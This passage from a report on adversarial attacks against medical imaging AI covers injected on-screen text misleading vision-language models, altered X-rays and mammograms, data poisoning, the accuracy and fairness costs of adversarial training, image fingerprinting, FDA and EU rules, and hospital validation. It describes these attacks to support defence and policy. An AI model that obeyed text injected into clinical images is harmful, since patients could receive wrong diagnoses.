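Writing that appeared only briefly, at the start or end of a clip, reduced performance less. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 0.71 and 0.73 in those tests, and it sometimes flagged a suspicious watermark. On ten clips that showed bleeding, on-screen text falsely indicating that there was none cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.77. On ten clips without bleeding, text falsely reporting it cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03. Prompting the models to reason step by step improved Qwen 2.5-VL's performance but worsened GPT-o4-mini-high's. Ten clips are too few to measure accuracy precisely on any single task, but the overall falls are far too large to be due to chance.

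These figures do not cover the newer models that now exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks better than its predecessor, so later models may do better again. But text injection still reduced its correct answers by nearly half, and hospitals should not assume that a newer model is safe until someone has tested it against attacks. The models tested were also general-purpose, not products built for cancer diagnosis or surgery.

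The chest X-ray study tested three image classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In tests for many diseases at once, altering the X-rays with an image generator cut DenseNet's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.49, ResNet's from 0.78 to 0.45 and EfficientNet's from 0.80 to 0.44.

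No defence fully restored clean performance. Smoothing or compressing the altered images raised EfficientNet's score only from 0.44 to 0.46. Adversarial training did best, at 0.54, but this recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance and left the model barely better than guessing.

Part of that fall may not reflect errors by the models. A clinician who reviewed the altered images kept the original interpretation for 95.9% of them in a simpler test on a single disease, but for only 73.8% in the test on many diseases. The alterations therefore changed the clinician's interpretation of about a quarter of the images in the second test, and a model that changed its answer on those images was not necessarily wrong. The study also compared defences only on altered X-rays, so it doesn't show whether or how much adversarial training reduced the models' performance on ordinary ones.

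### What hardening costs on ordinary scans

Hardening a model can lower its performance on unaltered images because some of the patterns that help it are also easy to disturb. Mouton and colleagues demonstrated this by slightly altering training images so that an ordinary model mistook each one for a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelling each image with that class. To a specialist, the new training set would have looked like normal images with wrong labels, since only the faint patterns the alteration added matched the new labels.

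A second model trained on this set still scored 59% on unaltered bowel-tissue images, where guessing would score 11%. The faint patterns therefore carry information about the tissue, and a model that learns to ignore them loses that information. Across the five image sets, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. It fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on bowel tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. All of these images were tiny, and larger ones might give different results.

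In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) used larger images, including mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on lung ultrasound, but not on chest X-rays or mammograms. It gave the mammogram model little protection, though. At most attack strengths, that model was no more than five points more accurate than the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that high-resolution images are harder to attack. Another possible reason is that they trained the mammogram model against much smaller alterations than they used for the X-ray model. Their own method, which added images with varied contrast and other changes to the training, protected the mammogram model better without reducing clean accuracy. How much clean accuracy a model loses therefore depends on how the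 developer hardens it.

The strongest evidence that a model can be made more robust without losing performance comes from a June 2026 study of CT scans. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on new attacks generated during training. A strong attack changed the original model's answer about 52% of the time. After the training, it succeeded 7% of the time, or 13% when the training also covered locating objects. The model's ability to detect and locate objects showed no statistically significant change.

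A hospital should be careful about applying that result to patients, because the scans showed a plastic block with cylindrical inserts. The model estimated how visible each insert would be to a person, to check image quality at different radiation doses. A cylinder in uniform plastic is a much simpler target than a tumour in a breast, so the model may have had few useful faint patterns to lose. The protection was also limited, since a simple one-step attack with larger changes to each pixel still succeeded up to about 60% of the time.

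Adversarial training also had a small drawback in *RobMedNAS*, a study of models that generate medical images. For one existing model, it raised the overlap with the correct outline of bone by about 0.2 under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by nearly 0.01 on clean data.

Tests on everyday photographs suggest a larger and more persistent loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust published models in each of its categories were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary model. The gap has narrowed over the years but not closed. Some of it may reflect differences in model size and training data, because the study did not compare the same models before and after hardening. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical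 setting, the loss of accuracy can remain even with unlimited training data. If the same is true of real scans, collecting more of them will not remove the loss.

Medical studies report anything from no measurable loss to a loss of 12 points, with the largest losses on the smallest images. The three-point loss in the invented example is plausible, but a hospital cannot take that or any other figure from the literature.

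### Which patients bear the cost

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss for some patients. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reported that models with similar accuracy on every class of photograph performed very unevenly across classes after adversarial training. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* that a hardened model correctly classified 71.9% of ships under attack but only 21.2% of cats. Its accuracy on clean photographs was also uneven.

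The proposed explanation is that cats look like dogs and several other animals in the dataset, while ships look like little else. Adversarial training minimises the average error, so it can increase errors on the classes that are hardest to separate if that lowers the average. In breast screening, the equivalent might be faint cancers in dense tissue, which look most like healthy breast. This worry is reasonable, but the evidence comes from photographs of animals and vehicles, so it is not a finding about breast screening.

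The evidence that adversarial training affects some groups of people more than others is thinner than it first appears. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, write that adversarially trained models often show more bias against minority groups, but the work they cite appears to be a later version of *To be Robust or to be Fair*, which compared kinds of object. Cresswell's (2025) review of the wider literature, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, also concludes that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and widens gaps between classes. These findings do not show that hardening a medical model harms women more than men, or one ethnic group more than another, but they give a hospital good reason to check.

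Training the model to treat groups more equally, the obvious remedy, has side effects. Cresswell cites work in which such corrections moved training examples closer to the boundary between two answers, where a smaller alteration is enough to change the result. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that methods for closing the gaps between groups tended to do so by making performance worse for everyone.

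The size of the gap can therefore be a poor guide. In the pneumonia work that AuntMinnieEurope described, retraining for fairness raised sensitivity more in men than in women, which widened the gap from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at the gap would see a setback, even though sensitivity had risen in both sexes. It should compare each group's sensitivity in the original and hardened models, both on ordinary data and under attack. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* that a model that seems fair on ordinary data can become very unequal once someone alters its input. Even group figures can mislead, because similar averages can conceal large differences between individual patients, as Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *DuetMoE*.

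### The break-even calculation

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack cuts the original model's sensitivity from 90% to 10% and the hardened model's from 87% to 70%. Let q be the share of women with cancer whose mammograms someone has altered to hide it. The two models then find these shares of all cancers:

original: 0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q

hardened: 0.87 × (1 − q) + 0.70 × q

The hardened model is 0.03 behind on every cancer that nobody attacks and 0.60 ahead on every cancer that somebody does. The two models find equally many when 0.03 × (1 − q) = 0.60 × q, which gives:

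q = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.60) ≈ 4.8%

Of every 10,000 women screened, 60 have cancer, and 4.8% of 60 is about three. If attackers hide fewer cancers than that per 10,000 screens, the original model finds more cancers overall than the robust model, even though it fails badly on the ones they attack.

An attacker who broke into the hospital's network and altered every mammogram would affect 4.8% of a year's cancers in about 17 days. If the hospital expects such a break-in to go unnoticed for a month, the chance of one would have to exceed about 58% every year for hardening to increase the average number of cancers found. That would be a very pessimistic estimate, since no confirmed attack is on record anywhere.

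The answer changes a great deal with the two performance figures:

| Sensitivity lost on clean scans | Sensitivity gained under attack | Share of cancers attacked at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 points | 0% |
| 1 point | 60 points | 1.6% |
| 3 points | 60 points | 4.8% |
| 12 points | 60 points | 16.7% |
| 3 points | 5 points | 37.5% |

If hardening does not reduce performance on clean images, as in the CT study, it is worthwhile against even the rarest attack, assuming it has no other drawbacks. If it gives only five points of protection, roughly what Martínez-Martínez and colleagues got from standard adversarial training on mammograms, it would almost never justify a three-point loss on clean images. This comparison is loose because the studies did not report sensitivity in this form. A hospital should check that the claimed protection is real before spending much time estimating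 how likely an attack is.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If hardening lowered specificity by one percentage point, the hospital would call back about 99 more healthy women for every 10,000 screened.

The calculation also leaves out the radiologist, who probably makes hardening less valuable. Cancers that a model misses when there is no attack tend to be hard to see, whereas an attack can make a model miss a cancer that is obvious to a person. Suppose radiologists caught 20% of the extra cancers that the hardened model misses without an attack, and 60% of the extra cancers that the original model misses under attack. The break-even share would then rise from 4.8% to about 9%. This assumes that radiologists examine the image themselves and do not simply accept the model's answer.

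### Arguments that the count leaves out

A hospital needs an estimate of q to compare the expected numbers of missed cancers, and nobody has the data for a good one. It might instead choose the model that minimises its largest possible regret, meaning the extra cancers it would miss by having chosen the wrong model. If it chooses the original model and attackers alter the scan of every woman with cancer, it misses 36 more cancers per 10,000 screens than it would have with the hardened model. If it chooses the hardened model and no attack comes, it misses 1.8 more than it would have with the original, so under this rule it would choose the hardened model.

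This rule gives the same answer however unlikely the worst case is, which is a problem because the hardened model will almost certainly miss some women's cancers every year. A hospital needs more than the possibility of a disaster to justify that harm. It only has to judge whether attackers could plausibly hide three cancers in every 10,000 screens, averaged over the years it will use the model, so it doesn't need an exact value for q.

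Hardening can also be criticised as unfair, because most of the women it harms are not the ones it protects, and nobody asked whether they would accept the loss. This objection is weaker if the loss is spread evenly, because no woman knows in advance whether an attacker will choose her scan. Hardening then adds a 1.8 in 10,000 chance of a missed cancer for each woman and removes some of her risk from attacks. Each woman has reason to want the model that gives her the better overall odds, which is also the one that finds more cancers in total.

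That reply fails if the loss is concentrated. Suppose that all 1.8 extra missed cancers occur among the fifth of women with the densest breasts, who in this example have 12 of the 60 cancers. Their sensitivity would fall by 15 points while everyone else's stayed the same. These women would bear all the harm of a defence that protects all 10,000, which would be unfair even if the defence reduced total harm. The hospital could reasonably reject the hardened model, or keep the original model for that group, even if attacks were common enough to pass the break-even point.

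A woman with a missed cancer needs treatment just as urgently whether the miss was deliberate or accidental, and the hospital is choosing how many women will be in that position. Many people feel that deliberate harm is worse, and an attacker is certainly more blameworthy than a manufacturer whose model makes an honest mistake. Someone could also argue the opposite, that the extra ordinary misses are worse because the hospital would cause them by its own choice of model, while a criminal would cause the others. Neither argument settles much, since the hospital knows that both models will miss cancers and must pick one.

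There are better reasons to give attacks extra weight. A successful attack might frighten women away from screening, and an unprotected hospital might attract more attackers. Both are further harms, so they belong in the calculation. If the hospital counted each cancer hidden by an attacker as twice as bad as an ordinary miss, the break-even share would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. At ten times as bad, it would fall to 0.5%, or one attacked cancer in about 33,000 screens. A hospital that uses a weighting that large should say so openly, because it would be accepting up to ten ordinary missed cancers to prevent one hidden by an attacker.

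Averages are least helpful when attackers target specific patients. An attack on one politician or one former spouse barely changes q, but it lowers that patient's chance of a correct result from 90% to 10%. A fixed budget for protection is usually better spent on keeping these attackers from accessing scans than on changing the model for everyone.

Attacks on a whole group raise a stronger objection. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted one sex's training labels for a model that predicts lung cancer from CT scans. As they corrupted more labels, a measure of unfairness between the sexes rose close to 1, where 0 means equal treatment. When they first removed much of the information about patients' sex from the data the model used, the measure never rose above 0.046. This kind of defence can therefore work well against such an attack, but it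 differs from the hardening that the invented hospital is considering. Anyone worried about harm to a particular group should ask for protection against poisoning and for results by group.

Clustered harm is harder to weigh. Thirty missed cancers in one month could overwhelm a clinic once discovered, and would damage public trust more than thirty spread over several years. But a cluster is also easier to notice. Once the hospital discovers the attack, it can reread the affected mammograms and call the women back, perhaps within weeks. The cancers a hardened model misses in ordinary use prompt no such review, because nothing marks those scans as suspicious. Clustering therefore strengthens the case for hardening only if the hospital would be slow to discover an attack.

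### Protecting the images instead

The hospital's third option is to keep the original model and make it harder for anyone to alter images before they reach it. Finlayson and colleagues propose doing this with a digital fingerprint. When the scanner takes an image, it computes a short code from all the pixels and signs it with a secret key. Just before the model processes the image, software computes the code again and compares it with the signed one. If even one pixel has changed, the codes won't match, and the hospital can fetch a fresh copy or send the scan straight to a radiologist.

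Fingerprint checks do not reduce sensitivity on ordinary scans, as long as they rarely fail by mistake. They also detect changes of any size, including invisible noise, a painted-out tumour and hidden writing, equally well, whereas the hardened model's 70% sensitivity holds only for alterations within the limit the manufacturer tested. The checks are especially valuable for models that follow instructions, because the defences in the oncology study achieved so little.

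The published attacks suggest where protection is needed. Zhang and colleagues think attackers are most likely to get in through the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model, particularly when the model runs on a remote server. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans reach a hospital from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that even a malicious browser extension could change a request before it reaches an outside AI provider. A hospital can digitally sign images from its own scanners, but a fingerprint added when a disc arrives proves only that nobody has altered the image since then.

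Fingerprints also do not protect against poisoned training data, or against a person who manipulates the picture as it is taken, for example by turning the camera. Compression and resizing change pixels, so the hospital has to sign the image again after each legitimate change. An attacker who takes over a system that can sign images can then sign altered ones.

Researchers lack solid measurements of how many attacks such protection stops in a working hospital, but the invented example shows how effective it would need to be. If it stopped half of all attacks and the original model then read clean copies of those scans, the hardened model would do better only if attackers targeted more than 13% of cancers, compared with 4.8% without the protection. If the protection stopped three-quarters of attacks, the original model would do at least as well as the hardened one even if attackers targeted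 every woman with cancer.

The hypothetical hospital takes all its mammograms on its own scanners, so it should keep the original model and focus on protecting the images. A skin clinic that accepts photographs from patients' phones can't control the images before they arrive, so hardening the model may be worth a small loss in performance. If a manufacturer can offer a hardened model with no measurable loss in performance for any patient group, a hospital has good reason to use it and protect the images as well.

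## Validating the system before it is used on patients

The invented hospital has so far seen only the manufacturer's figures for whichever model it prefers, and those figures come from other hospitals' scanners and patients. It should test the model on its own mammograms before clinicians see any output, but the law does little to make it do so because the binding rules on attacks apply mainly to manufacturers. Regulators recommend more than the law requires, and the case for local testing is largely ethical.

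### What US law requires

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to manufacturers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Almost any networked diagnostic model fits that description. Before selling one, the manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, and a list of every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software component. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must supply patches, including patches for critical weaknesses as soon as possible.

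These duties suit ordinary software flaws, which a programmer can usually fix without side effects. An adversarial weakness is part of what the model learned, so removing it may mean retraining the whole model, possibly with a loss of accuracy on ordinary scans. Section 524B does not mention adversarial inputs.

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, separately requires hospitals to assess risks to the integrity of electronic patient data as well as its confidentiality. An altered mammogram is a failure of integrity, so the assessment should cover the route from the scanner to the model. FDA rules do not require a hospital to check a model's accuracy on its own patients.

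### What the FDA recommends

The most detailed official advice on validation is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. Guidance has no legal force, and this one was still a draft in October 2026. That month, the agency made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A hospital can already use the draft as a checklist and ask the manufacturer which parts it followed.

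The FDA wants manufacturers to take test data from different clinical sites than the training data, and to keep the test data away from the developers. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising quirks of a particular scanner. One site is generally too few. The agency suggests that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate, preferably in different settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. Even three can be too few, because if they all use the same brand of scanner, a hospital with another brand would learn very little from the results.

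For models that help clinicians read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which clinicians read scans both with and without the model. This tests the clinician and model together, because a model that is accurate alone can still fail to improve clinicians' decisions. But a reader study on ordinary scans does not show whether clinicians would notice an error caused by an adversarial input.

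The FDA's draft lists seven threats that an attacker could cause or exploit: data poisoning, model evasion (the agency's term for adversarial inputs), model theft, leaks of patient data, overfitting, bias and drift. The FDA suggests countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks on incoming data. It asks manufacturers who use adversarial training to explain how they handled any loss of accuracy, and the hypothetical hospital should ask for the same explanation.

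This part of the FDA's draft has two weaknesses. It lists adversarial training as a possible defence against data poisoning, although adversarial training does nothing about wrong training labels like those in Kulkarni and colleagues' pneumonia experiment. And the only security tests it sets as a minimum are fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed data, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. A manufacturer could run both without measuring how often a subtly altered scan fools the model.

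The American College of Radiology criticised the draft for a different gap. It objected that the FDA encourages monitoring after sale but does not require it, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

The FDA reissued its final cybersecurity guidance in February 2026, mainly to match new quality-system rules that took effect that month. It recommends that manufacturers work out who might attack a device and how, test the defences, and tell hospitals how to set the device up securely. The guidance is advice, except where it restates section 524B. AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, has published CR515:2025, a voluntary report on the cybersecurity of devices that use machine learning. If a manufacturer says it followed either document, the hospital has learned something about the manufacturer's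 process but should still ask for the test results.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which can produce text or images. The request does not concern the invented hospital's two models because they only produce a score. It could apply to a model that drafts a report from a mammogram, which is the kind of model most exposed to prompt injection.

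*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an FDA proposal to judge risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing a clinician towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that clears women of breast cancer without a radiologist would be near the top of both.

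Supervision lowers the risk only if the supervisor can recognise an error. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA highlights some functions whose users may be unable to tell whether an output is correct. A model misled by a hidden instruction could pose the same problem if its report is fluent and plausible.

Before sale, a device would go through benchmark tests and then "clinical confirmation", which might be a study on past patients or a period of running unseen alongside normal care. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to do so. For attacks, this would be a poor trade. Monitoring can reveal ordinary errors because they keep occurring, but a device may run for years before anyone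 attacks it, and clean results until then would not show whether it can resist an attack.

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper. Business groups broadly liked the scheme. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes a "meaningful conceptual advance" but asks for refinements and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the telemedicine group ATA Action called for manufacturer accountability and for change plans agreed in advance.

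Lawyers and regulatory specialists were more critical. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the scheme does not settle which software counts as a medical device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels match the existing device classes. Lenz objects that the FDA wants manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance but does not discuss how to set them for a device whose answers vary. This problem seems more basic, because nobody can tell whether a device has passed without those criteria. Formal guidance may be years away.

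### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions normally needs such an assessment, so nearly all diagnostic models are high-risk. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate approval and can keep a single set of technical documents.

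Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

Article 15 goes further than section 524B by naming adversarial inputs in binding law. But it doesn't specify a perturbation limit, an attack to test against or a pass mark, and it leaves much of that detail to technical standards. Its general security duty also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which describes hackers better than the insiders who worried Finlayson and colleagues, such as a doctor who is entitled to submit the photograph.

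These duties are due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, after the 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them by a year. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the device rules under which most of these duties would not apply directly to medical devices. A hospital signing a contract that runs past 2028 should therefore check the current consolidated text. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in software development, including information security, but it does not mention adversarial inputs.

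The Act will also require hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the model, assign trained people to oversee it, and make sure that any input data they control suit the model's purpose. None of these duties requires a hospital to test the model's accuracy locally before using it.

### The hospital's own test

A hospital can follow all of these rules and still not know whether the model works on its own mammograms, because approval means only that the model did well enough on other patients. The hospital has an ethical duty to check, since it has the scans and the women whom a local failure would harm have no way to check for themselves.

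The hospital should begin by writing down the criteria the model must meet, before anyone has seen a result. The FDA recommends this to manufacturers because people who already know the outcome tend to find reasons to accept it. The hospital might set a minimum number of known cancers that the model must find and a maximum number of healthy women it may flag. Somebody other than the project's main supporter should have the authority to reject the model.

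The first test uses archived scans. The hospital should include scans from consecutive patients on every scanner it uses, rather than pick clear examples. The cancers recorded in an archive are mostly ones that radiologists found, which makes any model look better than it is, so the test set should also include women whose cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds.

Validation should account for the scans a model refuses to read. In a hypothetical example from the FDA's draft, two devices use the same diagnostic model to detect skin disease in phone photographs, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. That device seems more accurate because many of the photographs it rejects are really just hard to diagnose. Refusals can make a hardened model look more accurate in the same way, since input checks and close votes can lead it to decline an answer. If a hardened model finds 87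 of 100 cancers, misses 10 and refuses 3, the manufacturer could report 87 out of 97, or almost 90%. The hospital should count the refusals as misses and report 87%, unless a radiologist is certain to read every refused scan.

The robustness claim also needs a local test, because Ghamizi and colleagues found that conclusions about robustness changed with the dataset. The hospital probably lacks the skill for this, but it can require in the contract that an independent team attack an isolated copy of the model using local, de-identified mammograms. Nobody should run this test on the live system. Even a good result cannot rule out poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a particular mark appears in the image. A test without that mark will not reveal the problem. To assess that risk, the hospital depends on the manufacturer's records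 of where the training data came from and who could change it.

The next step is a silent trial, also called shadow deployment. The model analyses each new scan as it would in real use, but the radiologists don't see its output and care goes on as before. This reveals practical faults that an archive test can miss, such as missing views, images in the wrong format, failed fingerprint checks or results that arrive too late to be useful. It does not test how clinicians and the model work together.

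A silent trial also creates an ethical problem. If the model flags a mammogram that the radiologists have cleared and nobody checks it, a woman may go home with a cancer that the model had flagged. But if radiologists check every flag, the trial is no longer silent, and the hospital is relying on a model it has not validated. One reasonable compromise is for a radiologist who is not doing the routine readings to review the strongest disagreements in regular batches, and to recall a woman only on the basis of their own reading of the scan. The hospital should decide how to handle these disagreements before the trial begins.

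### How many cancers the test needs

Suppose the invented hospital screens its 10,000 women every year. One month of silent running would cover about 830 mammograms, nearly all from healthy women, which is enough to measure a specificity of around 90% to within about two points. But only about five of those mammograms would come from women with cancer, which is too few to measure sensitivity as precisely, because sensitivity is calculated from the cancers alone.

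For a sensitivity p measured on n cancers, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 cancers and a sensitivity of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100), or about six points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The hospital sees 60 cancers a year, so even this rough estimate requires 20 months of new or archived screening data. The hospital should count women rather than images, because a model that misses a cancer in one view is more likely to miss it in the next.

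A sample of 100 is still useful for catching a serious failure. Suppose that the hospital accepts a model only if it finds at least 84 of the 100 cancers:

| True local sensitivity | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 87% | 85% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 70% | 0.1% |

This test would almost certainly reject a model that works badly on the local scanners. But it would usually pass both the original model and the hardened one, so it cannot show whether the three-point gap between them is real.

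To detect that gap, the hospital could run the original model on one group of women with cancer and the hardened model on another. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Together these conventions give the factor 7.85 in the formula for the size of each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

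Two such groups contain about 3,540 cancers, which would take this hospital 59 years.

Running both models on the same mammograms is far more efficient. With separate groups, one model may do worse simply because its patients had fainter cancers, and it takes a large sample to even this out. When both models read the same scans, the difficulty is identical. Cancers that both models find, or that both miss, do not affect the comparison, so the only uncertainty comes from the cancers on which they disagree. If D is the share of those cancers, the number needed is roughly:

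n = 7.85 × D / 0.03²

If 4% of cancers are found only by the original model and 1% only by the hardened one, then D, the share found by just one model, is 5%, and the hospital needs about 440 cancers in total. If the figures were 6% and 3%, it would need about 785. The hospital needs fewer cancers when the two models make similar mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, D would be about 20%, and the hospital would need roughly 1,780 cancers, though it could still use the same ones for both models. Two versions of one product should share most of their errors, but hardening changes which patterns a model relies on, so the hospital should estimate D from its first hundred cases.

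This hospital would need more than seven years to collect even 440 cancers. If it used only 100, with the same 4% and 1%, it would measure a loss of three points with a margin of error of about four. The hardened model could be anywhere from one point better than the original to seven points worse. Eight hospitals of the same size could together collect the 440 cancers in a year.

The benefit of hardening is much easier to confirm than any loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In the invented example, an attack cuts the original model's sensitivity to 10% and the hardened model's to 70%. A test on 100 altered mammograms of women with cancer would measure the 70% to within nine percentage points, and even 61% is far above 10%. One hospital can therefore confirm most of the benefit on its own, at least against the attacks its testers try, but it needs partners to measure the loss.

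Results for smaller groups are even less certain. In this example, the fifth of women with the densest breasts have only 20 of the 100 cancers, so the margin of error for a model's sensitivity in that group is about 13 percentage points. The FDA wants reasonable numbers of patients in each group, but it expects statistically conclusive results only for groups about which the manufacturer makes a claim. The hospital should review every cancer that one model found and the other missed, and record the woman's age, ethnicity and breast density and the scanner used. If three of the hardened model's four extra misses are in women with dense breasts, a radiologist should investigate, even though the numbers are too small to prove anything.

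### Testing again after an update

These results apply only to the version the hospital tested. A manufacturer may retrain its model, and the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which allows specified changes without a new application each time. A hospital may therefore receive an update that no regulator has reviewed individually. Its contract should give it advance notice of updates and the right to refuse or delay them, except perhaps for urgent security patches.

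The hospital can keep its test mammograms as a reference set and run the old and new versions of the system on them. This is quick because the hospital already knows which women had cancer. If the two versions agree on all 100 cancers in the set, they probably disagree on fewer than 3% of cancers in general. The manufacturer should never receive the reference scans, because training on them, even by accident, would invalidate later tests. The hospital should also add recent scans now and then, because an old set will not reveal problems with a new scanner.

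The manufacturer should repeat its attack tests, including adaptive attacks, on every retrained version of a hardened model. Retraining can create new weak points without changing the model's accuracy on ordinary scans, so neither a repeat of the ordinary-scan test nor the previous version's robustness result is enough to show that the new version is robust. After a change on the hospital's side, such as new image-compression software, at least the reference test and a short silent run are also needed.

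### What a small hospital owes its patients

At the same rate, a hospital that screens 1,500 women a year would find about nine breast cancers a year and would need 11 years to collect 100. It may also have no data specialist and only one or two radiologists who read mammograms. If a hospital is unable to run the test, it cannot have a duty to its patients to do so.

Many hospitals want manufacturers to evaluate these systems. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their products. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) had already asked the agency for post-deployment evaluation standards for manufacturers, and for help with the infrastructure that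 evaluation needs. Healthcare Dive found that when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to keep to its existing rules.

The hospitals are right that manufacturers have more expertise. A manufacturer can compare two versions of the system on thousands of cancers, and it makes no sense for every small hospital to attempt that. But some faults arise in a hospital's own scanners and network, so some local checks are still needed even if the manufacturer has a duty to test.

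Some of those checks take little effort and need few or no cancer cases. The hospital can run the model silently for a month or two and count how many women it flags and how many scans it rejects. If the manufacturer expects it to flag 10% of women and it flags 25%, something is wrong. The hospital can also confirm that images reach the model unaltered, and test the model on the few dozen cancers in its archive to catch a gross failure. For the other checks, it can join a regional group that pools results, or ask for results from a hospital with the same scanner and similar patients.

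A small hospital that cannot test a model as thoroughly as other hospitals do should still be able to use it where the alternative is worse care. A rural service that sometimes misses cancers because it has only one reader might do more harm by refusing a well-tested model than by using it after only basic local checks. The argument for refusing, that patients of small hospitals deserve the same testing as everyone else, is much stronger where the hospital already has enough skilled readers and wants the model mainly to save money, because its patients would then take on the extra uncertainty for little benefit.

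The hospital can also limit how much depends on the model. If it has only the manufacturer's evidence and a few basic checks, a radiologist should still read every mammogram, and the model should only add suggestions. The model should not clear women by itself or decide whose scan can wait. A small hospital that wants to give the model either role should first run the larger test, and will have to find partners to do so.

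## Designing clinician oversight that can catch a fooled model

A radiologist who reads every mammogram can catch some attacks on the model, but not all. If an attacker adds faint noise to a scan, the cancer is still visible and the radiologist can find it. If the attacker edits the cancer out and the radiologist receives the same altered scan, the radiologist sees a healthy breast and the model classifies it as healthy. A radiologist can also miss a visible cancer after seeing that the model cleared the scan.

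### When the scan looks unchanged

Noise can fool a model without affecting a radiologist because the two rely partly on different features of the image. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred 720 breast-screening exams by varying amounts and gave them to ten radiologists and a set of neural networks. Blurring, which removes fine detail, made the networks worse at detecting soft tissue lesions, such as masses, but had no effect on the radiologists. Much of the detail the networks had used lay outside the areas the radiologists found suspicious.

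An attacker can disturb patterns that the model depends on but a radiologist ignores. Microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, may be an exception, because blurring them hindered both radiologists and networks.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) suggests that experts may easily catch noise attacks, since the model's wrong answer won't match what they see. That is plausible for a radiologist who has already formed an independent opinion of the scan, but much less so for one who looks at the model's answer first.

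### The Pittsburgh study of altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues were more worried about attacks that change the medical content of a scan. At the University of Pittsburgh, they collected 4,346 mammogram images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer. They trained a diagnostic model on most of the images, then built two image generators. One inserted cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms, and the other removed it from mammograms that showed cancer.

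The model correctly classified 44 of the 74 unaltered test images with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. After the researchers altered the 363 images it had classified correctly, it misdiagnosed 251 of them (69.1%). It missed 42 of the 44 cancers and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 images without it.

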